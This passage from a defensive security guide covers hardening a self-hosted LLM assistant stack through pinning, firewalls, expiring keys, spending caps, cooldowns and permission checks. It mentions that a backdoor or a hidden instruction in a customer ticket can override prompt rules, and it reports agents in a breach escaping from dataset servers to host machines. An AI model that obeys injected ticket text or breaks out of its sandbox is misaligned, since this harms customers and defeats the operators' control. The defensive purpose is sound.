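Pinning has to cover tools as well as models. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep, in which a harmless script named a package without fixing its version. If an attacker later publishes a malicious version of that package, the next run installs it, even though the script hasn't changed. A reviewer couldn't have found the malicious code because it didn't exist yet. Pinning the package prevents this and takes almost no effort.

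### An engine without internet access

Once the model is on a local disk, vLLM needs only the GPU and requests from LiteLLM, so a firewall can block every connection from the vLLM server to the internet. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline setting, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`, which prevents accidental downloads. Hostile code can ignore that setting, so the shop has to enforce the block outside the server.

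LiteLLM does need the internet, but only to reach a few model providers. The shop can list their addresses and block everything else.

These limits also help against flaws that nobody has found. A malware scanner has to recognise something suspicious in a file, and a vulnerability scanner needs an entry in a database, but a firewall can block a connection based on its destination alone. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) records that the LiteLLM malware of March sent stolen data to an outside address. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, the October malware did the same, checked GitHub every hour for new instructions, and fetched Python code from another server. A firewall that let the gateway contact only its model providers would have blocked these connections in the first minutes, before anyone had reported the release.

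An attacker stealing data through Ollama's memory leak needed one connection into the server and another out of it. Blocking either would have stopped the theft, even on a server that still had the flaw.

Attackers can sometimes send data out through a permitted address. If a build server may contact GitHub, malware on it could upload stolen passwords there. A compromised gateway could hide data in requests to a permitted model provider, using the attacker's own account. Isolation also does not stop an engine from returning false answers over its normal connection.

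Virtual machines separate programs more strongly than containers do, but they take more work to run. Containers share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can let an attacker out. In the July breach of Hugging Face, the agents got from the dataset servers to the machines those servers ran on. The shop should also block its servers from the internal address that issues temporary cloud credentials, unless they need it.

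### Keys that expire and limits on spending

A short-lived key gives a thief less time to use it. In October, the attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after taking them. Credentials valid for one hour would have expired by then, unless the malware was still running and could collect new ones. Cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock accept temporary credentials. Where a provider issues only permanent keys, the shop can use a separate key for each application and replace each one regularly.

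A budget set in LiteLLM doesn't limit a thief who calls OpenAI directly with the shop's key. The shop needs a limit in its account with the provider, or a small prepaid balance. If the shop normally spends $40 a day, a limit of $100 leaves room for busy days and caps the daily loss. But a thief who uses up the limit also shuts down the assistant.

LiteLLM's own budgets are still useful for catching ordinary faults and misuse of the keys it issues. In July 2026, two releases broke prompt caching for some users of the programming agent Claude Code. Prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper, and LiteLLM reports that affected teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold while the replies remained correct, so a spending alert would have revealed the problem.

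Updates can change which limits apply. LiteLLM's v1.95.0 stopped applying users' personal budgets to keys that belong to a team, reversing a change made one version earlier. An operator who relied on those budgets would have lost a limit by updating, so operators should test their limits after every upgrade.

### Permission checks outside the model

An instruction such as "only look up the current customer's orders" is part of the prompt, and a backdoor or a hidden instruction in a ticket can override it. The ticket service can enforce the same rule in ordinary code:

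1. When a customer logs in, the shop's login service issues a signed token that names the customer and expires soon afterwards.
2. The shop's code attaches this token to each lookup. The model supplies the order number but can't choose the customer.
3. The ticket service checks the signature and returns the order only if it belongs to that customer.

An attacker who controls LangChain can misuse the tokens of customers who are using the assistant at the time, but can't create tokens for anyone else. This limit holds only if LangChain has no database password that the attacker could use to bypass the ticket service. If the shop later lets the assistant issue refunds, the ticket service could also hold those above a set amount for an employee's approval.

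Gateways offer a coarser version of this control. LiteLLM *v1.83.3-stable* lets administrators assemble a limited set of tools, and *v1.100.0* enforces the sets assigned to teams, organisations and users. The check works even if the model does not follow its instructions. An attacker who controls LiteLLM can remove it, however, so the ticket service still needs its own check.

### Waiting or patching?

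An operator can wait until a release is a few days old before installing it, a practice developers call a *cooldown*. This would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which PyPI blocked within hours. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reviews 21 well-known attacks between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now waits at least three days by default, except for security fixes.

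The exception is necessary because a delayed security fix leaves a known flaw open, an objection that Willison (2025) also raises. A simple calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Let $m$ be the chance that a new release is malicious, $c$ the chance that somebody withdraws a malicious release during the wait, and $L_m$ the loss from installing it. Let $a$ be the daily chance that an attacker exploits a flaw the release would fix, $L_a$ the resulting loss and $D$ the number of days waited. The expected losses are roughly

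$$\text{install at once: } mL_m, \qquad \text{wait: } (1-c)\,mL_m + aDL_a.$$

Waiting is therefore better when

$$aDL_a < c\,mL_m.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one release in 2,000 is malicious, waiting three days avoids 90 per cent of those, and either kind of attack costs the shop $100,000. Installing a release at once then has an expected loss of $50. Waiting reduces this to $5 if the release fixes no security flaw.

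Now suppose the release fixes a flaw in a gateway open to the internet, and the daily chance of an attack is one in 1,000. Waiting three days adds $300, for a total of $305, so the shop should install the fix at once. If a firewall isolates the gateway and reduces the daily chance to one in 100,000, waiting adds only $3, and the total of $8 is again below $50, so the shop can wait. With these inputs, the break-even point is a daily chance of about one in 6,700.

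This suggests a practical rule:

- For an ordinary release, wait several days.
- For a fix to a flaw that attackers can reach in this installation, test it and install it the same day. If that is impossible, close off access to the faulty part until the update is ready.
- For a fix to a flaw that they can't reach, treat it as an ordinary release.

An operator should base the decision to skip the wait on an advisory from the project or an independent database, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix in its release notes. An attacker who also controls the project's account could publish a false advisory there too, so it is worth quickly checking a second source.

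CVE-2026-42208, the flaw in LiteLLM's key check, shows how little time an operator may have to apply a fix. Paganini (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, dates the fix to 19 April. According to Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, LiteLLM published an advisory on its project page on 20 April, and GitHub's global database, which many update tools rely on, listed it on the afternoon of 24 April. The first attack that Clark's team at the security company Sysdig observed came 36 hours after that listing, early on 26 April. The attacker directly targeted the tables that hold provider credentials and the gateway's own keys, but the team saw no sign that the attacker obtained a usable key.

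A three-day wait would have ended on 22 April, well before the attack, but a seven-day wait would have ended on the day of the attack. A tool that exempts security fixes might not have recognised this release as one until the 24th, a day and a half before the attack. Anyone who runs an exposed gateway should therefore follow its project page directly. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports that the maintainers also recommended a temporary change of settings for operators who couldn't upgrade immediately.

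### What a waiting period can't do

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a release's age is weak evidence of its safety. Sonatype sells tools that assess releases, but the point is sound. GitHub agrees that waiting does little against a backdoor that stays dormant. It also lists compromised build systems as a weakness of waiting, but the October LiteLLM release came from a compromised build system, and a one-day wait would have avoided it.

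Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the attack. McMahon discovered LiteLLM's March malware only because he had installed it. Automatic checks may greatly reduce this reliance on early installers. TecnoAndroid reports that several security companies identified the October release as malicious within six minutes of publication.

Waiting before installing a new release works less well against ordinary faults than against malicious code, because PyPI removes malicious releases while faulty ones often stay available. LiteLLM marked version 1.100.0 as stable on 5 September 2026, but it had a memory fault that caused outages for one customer. A corrected version followed on 9 September. On 12 September, a tool with a seven-day wait could have selected the faulty version, because the corrected one was only three days old. Someone therefore has to read the release notes before approving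 an update.

The wait also has to apply to whatever installs the package. Dependabot delays only the updates it proposes, so a build script that installs the newest LiteLLM can still get a release that is minutes old. Python installers such as uv have their own waiting-period settings. For a container, the shop can pin the image's hash so that it gets the same image even if the `latest` label moves to another one.

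Few open-source projects had set a delay before updating to new releases by spring 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular open-source repositories that used Dependabot and found that 135 had set up a delay between July 2025 and April 2026, when Dependabot still had none by default. The most common choice was seven days. One further project had no delay because it had written `default: 4` in its settings instead of `default-days: 4`. *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) found that half of the organisations it covered used at least one package within a day of its release.

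### Closing old releases to new files

A cooldown relies on a release not changing once it is old enough to install. On PyPI, one release can contain several files, such as builds for different operating systems or Python versions, and projects used to be able to add more at any time. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. Users who had pinned only the version number might then have installed it.

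Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attacks that added files to old releases. The March compromises of the LiteLLM and Telnyx packages had restarted a discussion that began in 2024.

The main objection was lost compatibility, because some projects added support for new Python versions to existing releases. PyPI checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Those projects now have to publish a new version instead, and users who pinned the old one have to update.

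PyPI advises users not to rely on the limit yet, partly because they have no standard way to confirm that a release is closed. The limit also doesn't fully protect anyone who waits seven days before installing a release, since an attacker can still add files to it during the second week. Pinning each file's hash protects against these late additions, because an installer that checks the hashes rejects any file whose hash isn't pinned.

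### What developers report

In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied which security problems AI developers discuss and how they solve them. They trained a classifier to find security discussions from Hugging Face models and linked GitHub projects, and collected 312,868 discussions. They analysed a sample of 753, 368 from Hugging Face and 385 from GitHub, and identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution.

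Problems with a project's own software and servers came up 945 times, and solutions to them 369 times. For outside packages and services, the figures were 339 and 289. Developers mentioned problems with models 164 times but solutions only 33 times, and problems with data 77 times but solutions only six times. One discussion could count several times.

The most common problem, in about a third of the discussions, was incompatibility between files, packages or machines. Many developers would call these ordinary bugs, so the figure of 945 overstates how much of the trouble involved attacks. Unsafe deserialization came up 85 times. Developers usually dealt with software problems through familiar fixes, such as replacing a vulnerable package, switching to safetensors or running a container with fewer permissions. For models, they mostly changed the prompt format or filtered the output, which leaves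 the weights unchanged.

These figures come from written discussions, and a proposed solution may never have reached users, but the shortage of fixes for models is a good reason to restrict what a model can do. Few projects adopted sandboxing and similar measures, and the researchers attribute this to the measures' complexity. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions referred to a CVE identifier, so an operator who watches only CVE lists will miss problems that developers are already discussing.

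### Official guidance and the cost of following it

Government guidance supports most of the measures above. The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024 with agencies from five countries. The guidance tells organisations to inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before running them on their main systems. It also recommends hardened containers or virtual machines, and firewalls that allow only listed connections.

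The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme requires organisations to install fixes for high-risk and critical flaws within 14 days. A 2021 directive from CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks by default to fix newer flaws on its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Both deadlines leave room for a short wait, but an operator who used the full two weeks would have patched the LiteLLM flaw far too late. Either rule can also fail to cover a dangerous flaw. BadHost scored 6.5, below the 7 at which the British deadline applies, and Clark notes that CISA had not listed the LiteLLM flaw when he wrote.

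These measures take time to maintain. A list of permitted addresses can break the assistant when a provider changes its servers, and pinned packages become outdated unless someone updates them. In an interview with ReversingLabs, the security specialist John Strand argues that delaying every new dependency is impractical for companies under pressure to ship updates, and could create further security problems. Exempting urgent fixes addresses part of this objection, but someone still has to decide which fixes are urgent.

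A shop with one engineer could begin with the permission check in the ticket service, a spending limit at each provider and a firewall around vLLM. These need little maintenance and work against many kinds of attack. A disposable machine for converting models can wait if the shop uses only safetensors from a maker it trusts, but a shop that loads pickle files from strangers needs one from the start.
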